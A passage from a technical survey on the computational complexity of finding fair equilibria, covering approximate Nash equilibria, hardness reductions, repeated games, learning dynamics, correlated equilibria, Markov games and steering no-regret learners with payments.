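A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and would swap payoffs if they swapped actions. For these games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) achieves a slightly better tolerance of 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.293. Its algorithm solves a series of zero-sum games and also needs no unproven assumption. It gives both players the same mixed strategy, so their expected payoffs are equal.

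Equilibria with identical strategies can be bad for both agents, even though they may seem ideal for fairness. The concert game, for example, is symmetric if the two actions are "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". Its only exact equilibrium with identical strategies is the mixed one, which is the worst of the game's three equilibria for both agents.

In *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg raise two further objections to approximate equilibria. First, some agents may care about small gains and deviate, and in a large population it may be difficult to find a tolerance that suits everyone. Second, an approximate equilibrium may look much better than any exact one, which makes it a misleading guide to what selfish agents can sustain. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 1 to 4, for example, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains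 1, a third of the range. If the tolerance is also a third of the range, mutual cooperation counts as an approximate equilibrium, although selfish agents would defect.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that, for any fixed tolerance, a game with n actions per player has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions, a number that grows with the logarithm of n. An algorithm can try all such combinations in roughly n^(log n) steps. This is far less than exponential time but still too long for large games. With 1,000 actions and logarithms to base 2, it is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with a billion for an algorithm that takes n³. The same search can look for a fair approximate equilibrium, because some of the combinations have payoffs close to those of the fairest exact equilibrium.

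In 2016, Rubinstein proved that this is close to the best possible for some small fixed tolerance, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. This unproven hypothesis states that following the path to its end takes exponential time in the worst case. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent preprints, by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude, that claim to refute a related hypothesis about logical formulas, but notes that the reported savings are too small to contradict the version for PPAD directly. Rubinstein's tolerance is an unspecified small constant, while the best algorithm achieves 0.30954, and nobody knows where between them the problem becomes hard.

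The guarantees get worse with more players. The best tolerance that Deng and colleagues report for three players is just above 1/2. A known method extends an algorithm with tolerance t to one more player with tolerance 1/(2 − t), which gives about 2/3 for four players and 8/9 for ten. With ten agents, an agent could therefore miss out on about 89% of the payoff range and still be within the guarantee. Deng and colleagues also prove, under the same hypothesis as Rubinstein, that for any fixed tolerance below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm works for every number of players. However, the number of players at which a given tolerance becomes unachievable may be very large.

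Games with short descriptions can be hard to solve even without that hypothesis. Consider games where each agent has two actions and interacts with only a few neighbours. If every agent chooses by tossing a coin, the result is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.5, because each agent plays its better action half the time. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance any fixed amount below 0.5 is PPAD-hard.

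A designer might instead allow a few agents to remain dissatisfied. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that this doesn't help in general if the PCP for PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture states that some problems in PPAD remain hard even when a solution is allowed to violate a fixed share of their conditions. OpenAI has announced a proof, but *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

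Ahunbay and colleagues studied a similar compromise for pure strategies in compactly described games. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has a pure equilibrium, or even a joint action in which every agent avoids its single worst reply. The problem becomes easy if only some agents must meet the standard. When each agent has five actions, a fast randomised algorithm can find a joint action in which 80% of the agents avoid their worst reply, or one in which 20% play a best reply. Either outcome treats agents unequally, so the designer would have to justify who is left out.

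### Finding a fair equilibrium

So far the designer has wanted any equilibrium. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) examines how hard it is to tell whether a game has a good one. It shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard kind into a two-player game that has a good equilibrium exactly when the formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Deciding whether a formula can be made true was the first problem proved NP-complete. A proposed setting of the variables is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one that makes the formula true in every case where one exists.

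The formula "x₁ or x₂" is small enough to work through. Each of its two variables can be true or false, and the formula is true unless both are false. In the corresponding game, both players have the same eight actions:

- four literals, x₁, not-x₁, x₂ and not-x₂, each of which sets one variable to true or false
- two variable actions, one for each variable
- one clause action, for the condition "x₁ or x₂"
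- one safe action, f

This table gives a player's own payoff:

| Own action | Other plays a literal | Other plays a variable or clause action | Other plays f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Variable action | 2, or 0 if the literal concerns that variable | −2 | −2 |
| Clause action | 2, or 0 if the literal makes the clause true | −2 | −2 |
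| Safe action f | 1 | 1 | 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose f. They get 0 each, and a player who switched alone would get −2.

Now suppose that both players mix equally between x₁ and not-x₂, which corresponds to making x₁ true and x₂ false. These literals never contradict each other, so both players get 1. Neither can gain by switching:

- Not-x₁ pays −2 against x₁ and 1 against not-x₂, for an average of −0.5. The same goes for x₂.
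- Either variable action pays 0 against one of the two literals and 2 against the other, for an average of 1.
- The clause action pays 0 against x₁, which makes the clause true, and 2 against not-x₂, again for an average of 1.
- The safe action pays 1.

If both players instead mix over not-x₁ and not-x₂, they still get 1 each, but setting both variables to false leaves the clause false and the formula unsatisfied. A player who switches to the clause action therefore gets 2 against either literal, so the mixture is not an equilibrium.

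The rest of the payoffs rule out other equilibria. Since f pays 1 against everything except f, each player must get at least 1 in any equilibrium where they don't both always play f. No pair of actions pays more than 2 in total, and only pairs of literals pay that much, so both players must use literals alone. If one of them played a variable's literals too rarely, the other could profit from the action for that variable. The players must also avoid playing a literal against its negation. They therefore both mix equally over the same literals, one for each variable, and these must satisfy the formula.

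With n variables, the only change to the table is that the payoff of 0 for a variable or clause action against a matching literal becomes 2 − n. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses yields a game with 701 actions per player, which a computer can write down quickly, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set the variables. A fast test for whether the game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1 would also be a fast test for whether the formula can be true.

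Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that each of these questions is NP-hard, even in symmetric two-player games:

- Does some equilibrium have a total payoff of at least k?
- Does some equilibrium give every player at least k?
- Is some equilibrium Pareto-optimal?
- Does some equilibrium give player 1 at least k?

The question about every player's payoff is the one that a designer would ask to maximise egalitarian welfare over the equilibria. Other welfare functions fare no better, since any sensible one prefers payoffs of 1 and 1 to payoffs of 0 and 0. For Nash welfare, which needs positive payoffs, the designer can add 3 to every payoff without changing the equilibria. The two kinds of equilibrium then score 16 and 9. (Maximising Nash welfare can also be NP-hard when no equilibrium is required.)

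Both players do equally well in every equilibrium of these games, so the hard part is determining whether any equilibrium gives both of them a decent payoff. This difficulty doesn't come from PPAD-hardness, since both players choosing f is an obvious equilibrium. A designer with a method that always finds an equilibrium might still get that one every time.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a Markov game has a pure-strategy equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any problem solvable with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, including every NP-complete problem.

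### Choosing among equilibria in advertising auctions

Conitzer and Sandholm's games exist only to encode formulas, but *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty also arises in a model of online advertising. Many advertisers now give a goal to a program, called an autobidder, which bids for them. In the model, each item goes to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. Each autobidder sets its bids by multiplying its advertiser's values by one number, and it tries to win as much total value as possible without spending more than that total. In an equilibrium, all autobidders achieve this at once.

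Earlier work proved that every such equilibrium achieves at least half of the greatest possible total value. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium achieves 51% of that total, or any other fixed fraction above one half. It is also NP-hard to find an equilibrium that is guaranteed to have noticeably more than half the value of the best equilibrium.

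Finding some equilibrium is trivial in the constructed games, so the hardness comes entirely from choosing a good one. The construction still resembles Conitzer and Sandholm's, with high and low bids representing true and false and groups of autobidders acting as logic gates, so it doesn't show that ordinary advertising markets are hard to improve. Welfare is also just the sum of value, regardless of which advertisers win it. But the result does show that a realistic auction rule doesn't remove the difficulty by itself.

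Better information makes the task easier in principle. If the auctioneer uses predictions of the advertisers' values to set minimum prices, the level of performance that is provably hard to reach rises as the predictions improve. Learning does not avoid the problem altogether. Anagnostides and colleagues also considered a broad set of outcomes that simple learning rules can reach without settling into an equilibrium, and showed that it is still NP-hard to guarantee a total value within a factor of about 1.22 of the best in that set.

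### When the search is easier

All these hardness results describe the worst case, which a designer may never encounter. For example, two-player games with random payoffs are usually easy. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved that most of them have an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions, so a search that tries small sets of actions first will probably end quickly. But games that arise in practice are not random, and the first equilibrium the search finds may not be fair.

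Exploiting the game's structure helps more reliably. In a graphical game, each agent is a point in a network, and its payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. The ring of ten agents is one example. Elkind and colleagues studied graphical games in which each agent has two actions and few neighbours, and the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops.

The method starts at the leaves of the tree and moves towards the agent chosen as its root. For each agent, it records which strategies could belong to an equilibrium of that agent's branch, given each possible strategy of the next agent towards the root. At the root, it selects a strategy, then works back outwards, giving each agent a strategy compatible with those already chosen. The records describe every equilibrium of the game, so the designer can search them for a fair one instead of accepting the first one found.

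If the records stay reasonably short, as they always do when the agents are arranged in a line, Elkind and colleagues can find an exact equilibrium that comes as close as desired to the highest total payoff or the highest minimum payoff. They can also look for equilibria in which the agents' payoffs are close together, or in which each agent gets nearly a specified amount. Questions of these kinds are NP-hard for two players with many actions.

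Even in a small game, the best equilibrium can require irrational probabilities. Elkind and colleagues describe a game with three agents in a line and whole-number payoffs. To achieve the highest total payoff of any equilibrium, one agent must choose an action with probability √5 − 2, or about 0.236, which a computer can't store as an exact fraction. Their algorithm therefore returns an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is slightly below the highest. Its running time also grows with the size of the largest payoff, and it doesn't cover networks with loops. In general networks, finding even one equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when every agent has few neighbours. Correlated equilibria are often easier to compute, although *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) reports hard cases for those too.

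If all agents have the same fair objective, the joint action with the highest score is an equilibrium, because no change can improve on it. A computer can find it by scanning the payoff table if the table is short enough, but in a compactly described game it may be too long. The agents could instead take turns making any change that raises the shared score, and they would eventually reach an equilibrium because the score can't rise forever. However, Ahunbay and colleagues note that this can take exponentially many steps, and their hardness results cover games in which all agents have identical interests.

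### Repeated games

Repeating a game adds so many equilibria that a fair one becomes easy to construct. This follows from the folk theorem. Suppose two agents play the same game forever and care about their average payoff. They can agree on a schedule of joint actions, and if one agent departs from the schedule, the other punishes it by holding it to its security value for the rest of the game. Any schedule that gives both agents more than their security values is then an equilibrium, because departing brings at most a brief gain before the punishment permanently lowers the agent's payoff.

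In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, the security value is 1, so permanent cooperation at 3 each is an equilibrium of the repeated game. So is a schedule in which agent 2 always cooperates while agent 1 defects 60% of the time, which pays agent 1 an average of 4.2 and agent 2 only 1.2. The folk theorem therefore makes many unfair outcomes stable as well as fair ones.

For two agents, the designer can efficiently choose among the equilibria of a repeated game. Littman and Stone (2005) turned the folk theorem into a polynomial-time algorithm for such games. Linear programming can find the punishments that deter deviation by solving two zero-sum games, in each of which one agent minimises the other's payoff. It can also find how often each joint action should occur to maximise the lower of the two average payoffs. The agents then follow a schedule with those frequencies.

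Repetition even removes the difficulty from Conitzer and Sandholm's games. Both players can choose x₁ in every round and get 1 each, whether or not the formula can be satisfied. If one player deviates, that player gets at most 2 in that round and at most 0 in each later round, because the other player then plays f forever. With a discount factor γ of at least 1/2, a player gains nothing by deviating. The threat of punishment prevents the deviations that the clause and variable actions made hard to rule out in a single round, so the players can get the good payoffs without solving the formula.

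With three or more players, the harshest punishment becomes hard to compute. Two agents who want to punish a third must choose their mixed strategies independently, so the probability of each pair of actions is a product of two unknowns. This makes the problem nonlinear, and the method for zero-sum games fails. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs et al.) proves that computing the harshest punishment is NP-hard with three players. It also proves that finding any equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is as hard as finding one in a single-round two-player game, which makes it PPAD-hard.

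The problem is hard partly because the punishers can't coordinate in secret. If they could share random choices that the offender couldn't see, they would act as a single opponent, and linear programming would work again. Halpern, Pass and Seeman later showed that punishers can do this with encryption. If the agents have limited computing power and standard forms of encryption are secure, a polynomial-time algorithm can find approximate equilibria of repeated games with any fixed number of players.

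In many practical games, the designer doesn't need the harshest punishment, because a known equilibrium is bad enough to serve as a threat. In the four-player public goods game, a lone free rider gets 25 dollars in that round instead of 20. If the others respond by never contributing again, the free rider gets 10 dollars in every later round. Contributing is therefore at least as good as free riding when the discount factor γ is at least 1/3, and the designer can calculate this threshold without a search.

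## Can agents learn their way to a fair equilibrium instead of computing it?

A designer who can't compute a fair equilibrium might hope that the agents will find one by trial and error. Economists have long used the same idea to defend the Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes this defence as the claim that players will eventually reach an equilibrium, however hard it is to compute.

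The hardness results also limit how quickly agents can learn an equilibrium. A computer can simulate learning agents, so if they always reached an equilibrium after a moderate number of easy steps, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem. Learning might still succeed slowly, but in many games the usual learning rules never settle at an equilibrium.

### Learners that circle the equilibrium

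In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to agent 2 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2, which is fair because each agent's expected payoff is 0.

Let x be agent 1's probability of heads minus 1/2, and let y be the same for agent 2. Agent 1's expected payoff is 4xy, and agent 2's is −4xy. Suppose each agent continually adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, at a speed equal to the slope:

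dx/dt = 4y, dy/dt = −4x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x), which is zero. The agents therefore stay the same distance from the equilibrium and move around it in a circle. If agent 1 shows heads too often, agent 2 shifts towards tails. Agent 1 then shifts towards tails to match, agent 2 shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

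Real algorithms move in discrete steps, and each step takes the agents farther from the equilibrium. With a step size of η, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 16η². If agent 1 starts at 0.7, agent 2 at 0.5 and η is 0.05, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 2% per step, and after 48 steps agent 1 has stopped showing heads.

On the circle, each agent shows heads half the time on average and wins as much as it loses. The average is therefore fair even though the agents never play the fair equilibrium for long. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes in its survey of earlier work that play can have good averages even when it diverges, repeats or is chaotic. It also lists methods that do converge in two-player zero-sum games, such as optimistic learning. An optimistic learner extrapolates from the previous and current slopes, so it reacts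 to where its opponent is heading. But convergence in zero-sum games doesn't carry over to games in general.

### What learning rules cannot guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced the problem to agents not knowing each other's payoffs. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Most learning algorithms are uncoupled because agents seldom see each other's rewards.

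Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The result holds even if the agents are not selfish or rational. It assumes that the rule is deterministic, that strategies change continuously over time in a way that depends smoothly on the current strategies, and that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out at a steady rate.

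One of their examples has three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. If differing always gives a payoff of 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action with probability 1/2. If one of agent 3's two ways of differing gives a payoff of a instead, agent 1 has to choose one of its actions with probability a/(a + 1) to keep agent 3 indifferent. When a is 1.1, agent 1 should move to about 0.524, but it doesn't know a.

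So when agent 1 is at 0.524 and the others are at 1/2, agent 1 must stay where it is, in case this is the equilibrium. The same is true at every nearby probability. Agent 1 therefore has no tendency to correct its own drift while the others are at 1/2, and neither does agent 2 or agent 3 in the same position. Disturbances die out only if these tendencies add up to more than zero, and here they add up to exactly zero.

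Uncoupled rules can still converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an agent that knows its game belongs to such a family also knows something about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, an agent can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own.

Twenty years later, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that convergence can fail even if every agent knows all the payoffs. Their proof uses this game, in which agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column:

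| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

All of the nine outcomes except Top–Middle, Centre–Left and Bottom–Right are equilibria. The mixtures between each of these six equilibria and the next are also equilibria, and together they form a closed loop.

The theorem covers deterministic rules whose next move depends continuously on the current strategies and that never move away from a Nash equilibrium. Convergence, in the theorem's strict sense, requires a continuous measure of the remaining distance that falls whenever the agents are not at an equilibrium and is constant across each connected set of equilibria. No rule of this kind converges in the game above, because the loop has a hole in it and the set of all strategies does not. Drawing every starting point steadily onto the loop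 would be like shrinking a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

Even reaching the loop wouldn't be enough for a designer, because it contains not only the outcome where both agents get a payoff of 1, but also outcomes where either agent gets 1 and the other gets −1.

Such loops are rare because almost any small change in the payoffs breaks them. When a game's equilibria are isolated points, a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it will converge, but somebody must already know that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that even a single step of this rule is hard to compute. The step gives the direction of a line that contains the equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can search a line for equilibria, so anyone who could compute the step quickly could also find the equilibrium quickly.

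Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless PPAD problems are easy, every rule that converges in all games likewise has individual steps that are too hard to compute. The conjecture is open, and they give reasons to think that the usual style of proof can't settle it.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help. Milionis and colleagues also found a range of games near the one above in which no rule converges to the approximate equilibria. In the 2022 version of their work, this holds for tolerances up to about 0.09 of the payoff range, but the result depends on the stronger assumption that the agents stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

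None of these theorems rules out agents that experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that random experimentation is enough to reach a pure equilibrium, if one exists, when agents remember the last two rounds. For example, an agent could repeat its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Once the agents have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it.

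This is effectively a blind search. If ten agents have five actions each and only one joint action is an equilibrium, their chance of playing it twice in a row is about 1 in 95 trillion. The search also doesn't favor fair equilibria. In the concert game, it settles permanently on either Bach or Stravinsky, with equal probability.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many agents with few actions each, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. But the rule doesn't let a designer control which equilibrium the agents reach.

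### What agents with low regret reach

Learning can guarantee something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret after T rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by using its best single action in every round, if the others had acted just as they did. Write a(t) for the joint action in round t. Then agent i's regret is

Rᵢ(T) = maxₐ′ Σₜ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))],

where a′ ranges over agent i's own actions. Simple algorithms can make the average regret, Rᵢ(T)/T, shrink towards zero whatever the other agents do. A typical one keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights.

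Now let σ be the record of play, so that σ(a) is the share of the T rounds in which the agents played joint action a. Dividing the formula by T gives

Rᵢ(T)/T = maxₐ′ E_σ[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] − E_σ[uᵢ(a)].

The right-hand side is the most agent i could gain by committing to one fixed action while the others follow σ. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain this way. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, then σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. As the average regrets vanish, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

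This result holds for any number of agents, and the agents don't need to know each other's payoffs. However, it describes only the record of play, which can keep moving within the set. The set can also be large. In the concert game, it includes going to Bach every night, going to Stravinsky every night, and alternating. Agent 2 has no regret about going to Bach every night, because it would have sat alone if it had gone to Stravinsky instead.

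The set can also include absurd behaviour. Suppose that each agent in the concert game can also stay at home, which always pays −1. A selfish agent should never do this, because either concert pays at least 0. Now suppose that a three-sided die sends both agents to Bach, to Stravinsky or home, with equal probability. Each agent expects (3 + 2 − 1)/3, or about 1.33. If agent 1 always went to Bach instead, it would expect only 1, because agent 2 would be there only a third of the time. Its other fixed choices would pay even less. Agent 2 would likewise expect at most 1, by always going to Stravinsky. Following the die is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it keeps both agents at home a third of the time.

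A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because an agent can respond to each recommendation separately. An agent told to stay home could go to a concert instead and get 0 rather than −1. To reach correlated equilibria, agents need a stronger kind of learning, which keeps swap regret low. Swap regret measures what an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for instance by going to Bach whenever it stayed home. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say ordinary low-regret learning reaches correlated equilibria, when it guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria.

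Efficient algorithms for low swap regret exist for one-shot games. Whether they also exist for games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, was still an open question when Farina and Pipis (2023) studied it in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*. Their algorithm keeps regret low against every replacement rule that is a linear function of the agent's strategy. Each round takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

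### The coin toss as an equilibrium

The fair coin toss that gave each agent in the concert game an expected payoff of 2.5 is a correlated equilibrium. When the coin lands on Bach, agent 2 knows that agent 1 is going there, so it gets 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. The other cases work the same way.

In general, let σ(a) be the probability that the signal recommends joint action a. The rule σ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i and every pair of its actions b and b′,

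Σ σ(b, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. An agent that receives the recommendation b can't gain by doing b′ instead.

These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff. For the concert game, write σ_BS for the probability that the signal sends agent 1 to Bach and agent 2 to Stravinsky, and so on. The program maximises t subject to:

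- 3σ_BB + 2σ_SS ≥ t and 2σ_BB + 3σ_SS ≥ t, so that both agents expect at least t
- 3σ_BB ≥ 2σ_BS and 2σ_SS ≥ 3σ_SB, so that agent 1 obeys
- 2σ_BB ≥ 3σ_SB and 3σ_SS ≥ 2σ_BS, so that agent 2 obeys
- the four probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1

Adding the two payoff conditions gives 5(σ_BB + σ_SS) ≥ 2t, so t can't exceed 2.5. The fair coin reaches that limit.

The designer can replace t with another measure of fairness. The plain sum and generalised Gini welfare also fit into a linear program, and Nash welfare leads to a slightly different kind of problem that computers can also solve quickly. Nash equilibria lack this advantage because the agents draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is a product of unknowns.

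For two agents with 50 actions each, the linear program has 2,501 unknowns and 4,900 obedience conditions, which a computer can handle easily. It also avoids the difficulty in Conitzer and Sandholm's games, where it is NP-hard to tell whether some Nash equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 1. If every clause has three literals with different variables, a signal can achieve that payoff while meeting the obedience conditions. It picks a variable at random for each player, then tells each one to play that variable or its negation. If the players' variables differ, the signal chooses between variable and negation at random for each player. If they are the same, it gives both players the same literal.

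The two literals never contradict each other, so both players get 1. From one player's point of view, the other's literal belongs to any given variable with probability 1/n and makes any given clause true with probability at least 1/n. These probabilities are just high enough to keep the variable and clause actions from yielding more than 1. The shared signal therefore gives both players a payoff of 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

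A shared signal has drawbacks. The agents need a source of randomness they all trust, and the arrangement is fair only before the toss, not on any one evening.

### Choosing the fairest signal in large games

The linear program needs one unknown for each joint action, so a game with twenty agents and five actions each would need about 95 trillion unknowns. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) gave an algorithm that avoids listing all the joint actions. It finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for many kinds of compactly described games, including graphical games. But it finds only one, and they showed that finding the best one is NP-hard in many of the same games.

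The difficulty of finding the best correlated equilibrium is easiest to see when all agents have the same payoff. Suppose 100 radios each use one of two channels, and every radio's payoff is the total number of neighbouring pairs on different channels. A best joint action is then an equilibrium, so the best correlated equilibrium must always recommend a best joint action. Finding one means splitting the network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard.

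Looking for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead doesn't help. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved that, in compactly described games, it is NP-hard to find one with a higher total payoff than the worst one. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) discusses what this result means for learning. A fast learning algorithm can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, but in the worst case nobody can guarantee that it reaches a good one.

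Games with several moves raise a similar problem even with two players, because a strategy must specify an action at every decision point. With 20 decision points and two actions at each, a player has more than a million strategies. Von Stengel and Forges (2008) proposed a signal that reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it concerns. In a two-player game without chance events, where the players never forget what they knew, a polynomial number of linear conditions describes every equilibrium of this kind, so a linear program can find the fairest one. With chance events, such as the dealing of cards, finding the best equilibrium becomes NP-hard.

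### Building the choice into the learning rule

Greenwald and Hall's Correlated-Q (2003) was an early attempt to make agents learn an equilibrium and choose among equilibria at the same time. Each agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of its return if the agents take joint action a in state s and follow the learned policy afterwards. In each state, the algorithm treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and uses a linear program to pick a correlated equilibrium σ. After the agents take joint action a in state s, receive their rewards and arrive in state s′, it updates the estimate:

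Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − β) Qᵢ(s, a) + β [rᵢ + γ Σ σ(a′) Qᵢ(s′, a′)],

where β sets the speed of learning and the sum runs over the joint actions a′ available in s′.

Greenwald and Hall tried four ways of picking the equilibrium. The utilitarian and egalitarian versions maximise utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, and the republican version maximises the highest individual payoff. In the libertarian version, each agent picks its own favourite equilibrium and plays its part in it. In the concert game, libertarian agents would go to different concerts, agent 1 to Bach and agent 2 to Stravinsky.

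In their experiments on small games, learning converged to equilibrium policies, but they had no proof that it always does. The agents must also see each other's actions and rewards, share a random signal, and solve a linear program that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman later constructed Markov games in which methods of this type can't find an equilibrium policy that stays the same over time, and the methods' estimates may cycle instead.

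### Equilibria that change over time

For a policy to stay the same over time (a stationary policy), it must give the same probabilities whenever the agents return to the same state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that even coarse correlated equilibria of this kind are PPAD-hard to find in Markov games. The result holds with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed tolerance. (If the equilibrium must hold only on average over the starting state, rather than from every state, the proof for a fixed tolerance relies on the PCP for PPAD conjecture.)

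The signal doesn't help because the players take turns. When only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to coordinate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is effectively a Nash equilibrium. It was therefore unclear whether the difficulty would disappear in games where players can coordinate.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. Coarse correlated equilibria in these games need not reduce to Nash equilibria, but the paper shows that stationary ones are still PPAD-hard to find, even with two actions per player.

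The problem becomes easy if the policy can also depend on the step number. The designer starts with the last step, where only immediate rewards matter, and solves a one-shot game in each state. The resulting payoffs become the future values for the step before, and so on back to the start. An endless game with discounting has no last step, but the designer can cut it off at a point where later rewards hardly matter. With γ at 0.9 and a tolerance of 1% of the payoff range, about 46 steps are enough. This method doesn't work for a stationary policy, because the best choice now depends on future values, which depend on the same policy.

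This calculation requires knowing the rewards and how the state changes. When agents have to learn these from experience, earlier methods either needed an amount of data that grew exponentially with the number of agents or produced policies that depended on the history of play. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm that needs an amount of data that grows only linearly with the number of agents. Each agent can run its own part of the algorithm, as long as they all share a source of random numbers.

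Farina and colleagues point out another way to make the problem tractable when one player controls the state. The agents draw one random number at the start, use it to choose a stationary policy for each of them, and never change those policies. Low-regret learning can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium of this type.

How often the agents use the signal affects fairness. Suppose they play the concert game every week with γ at 0.9. If they toss a fair coin once and always go to the same concert, each expects a return of 25, but one ends up with 30 and the other with 20. If they toss the coin every week, each still expects 25, but the typical gap between their returns falls from 10 to about 2.3. The weekly toss is easy to find in such a simple game. In larger Markov games, a signal that treats each visit to a state afresh is hard to compute, while a single toss at the start can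 stay tractable.

### Steering learners towards a chosen equilibrium

If low-regret learners could end up almost anywhere in a large set, a designer can try to push them towards the fair part of it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches the agents play and can pay them but can't fine them. The paper illustrates the need for steering with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating to hunt a stag but can also choose a safer, smaller reward. From three of the four starting points shown, the learners settle at the equilibrium that is worse for both.

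With unlimited money, the task is trivial. If the target is an equilibrium, the mediator can also succeed with payments that shrink to almost nothing. Suppose it wants both agents to go to Bach. It promises each agent a small bonus δ for going there. It also promises to compensate an agent that goes to Bach alone, with 2 + δ for agent 1 and 3 + δ for agent 2. Bach is now the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, so both learn to go there. Once they do, the mediator pays only the bonuses.

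The total budget has to grow with the number of rounds, T. A learner's total regret can keep growing even while its average regret vanishes, so over a long enough run it could forgo any fixed sum. But the average payment per round can fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), which is about 3% of the payoff range after a million rounds, ignoring factors that depend on the game.

Payments alone can't always steer agents to a mixed equilibrium, so Zhang and colleagues let the mediator give advice as well. This makes the fair coin toss a possible target. The mediator tosses the coin, tells both agents where to go and promises the same kind of payments for obeying. It can also learn the best equilibrium while steering the agents towards it, though more slowly. In games with several moves, if the mediator sees only the moves that the agents actually make, the payments it must be able to make in a single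 round grow with the number of rounds.

A fair outcome costs more to maintain if it is not an equilibrium. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* that steering agents to an arbitrary joint action can require a constant payment in every round. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the mediator would have to pay each agent at least 2 every round to keep them cooperating.

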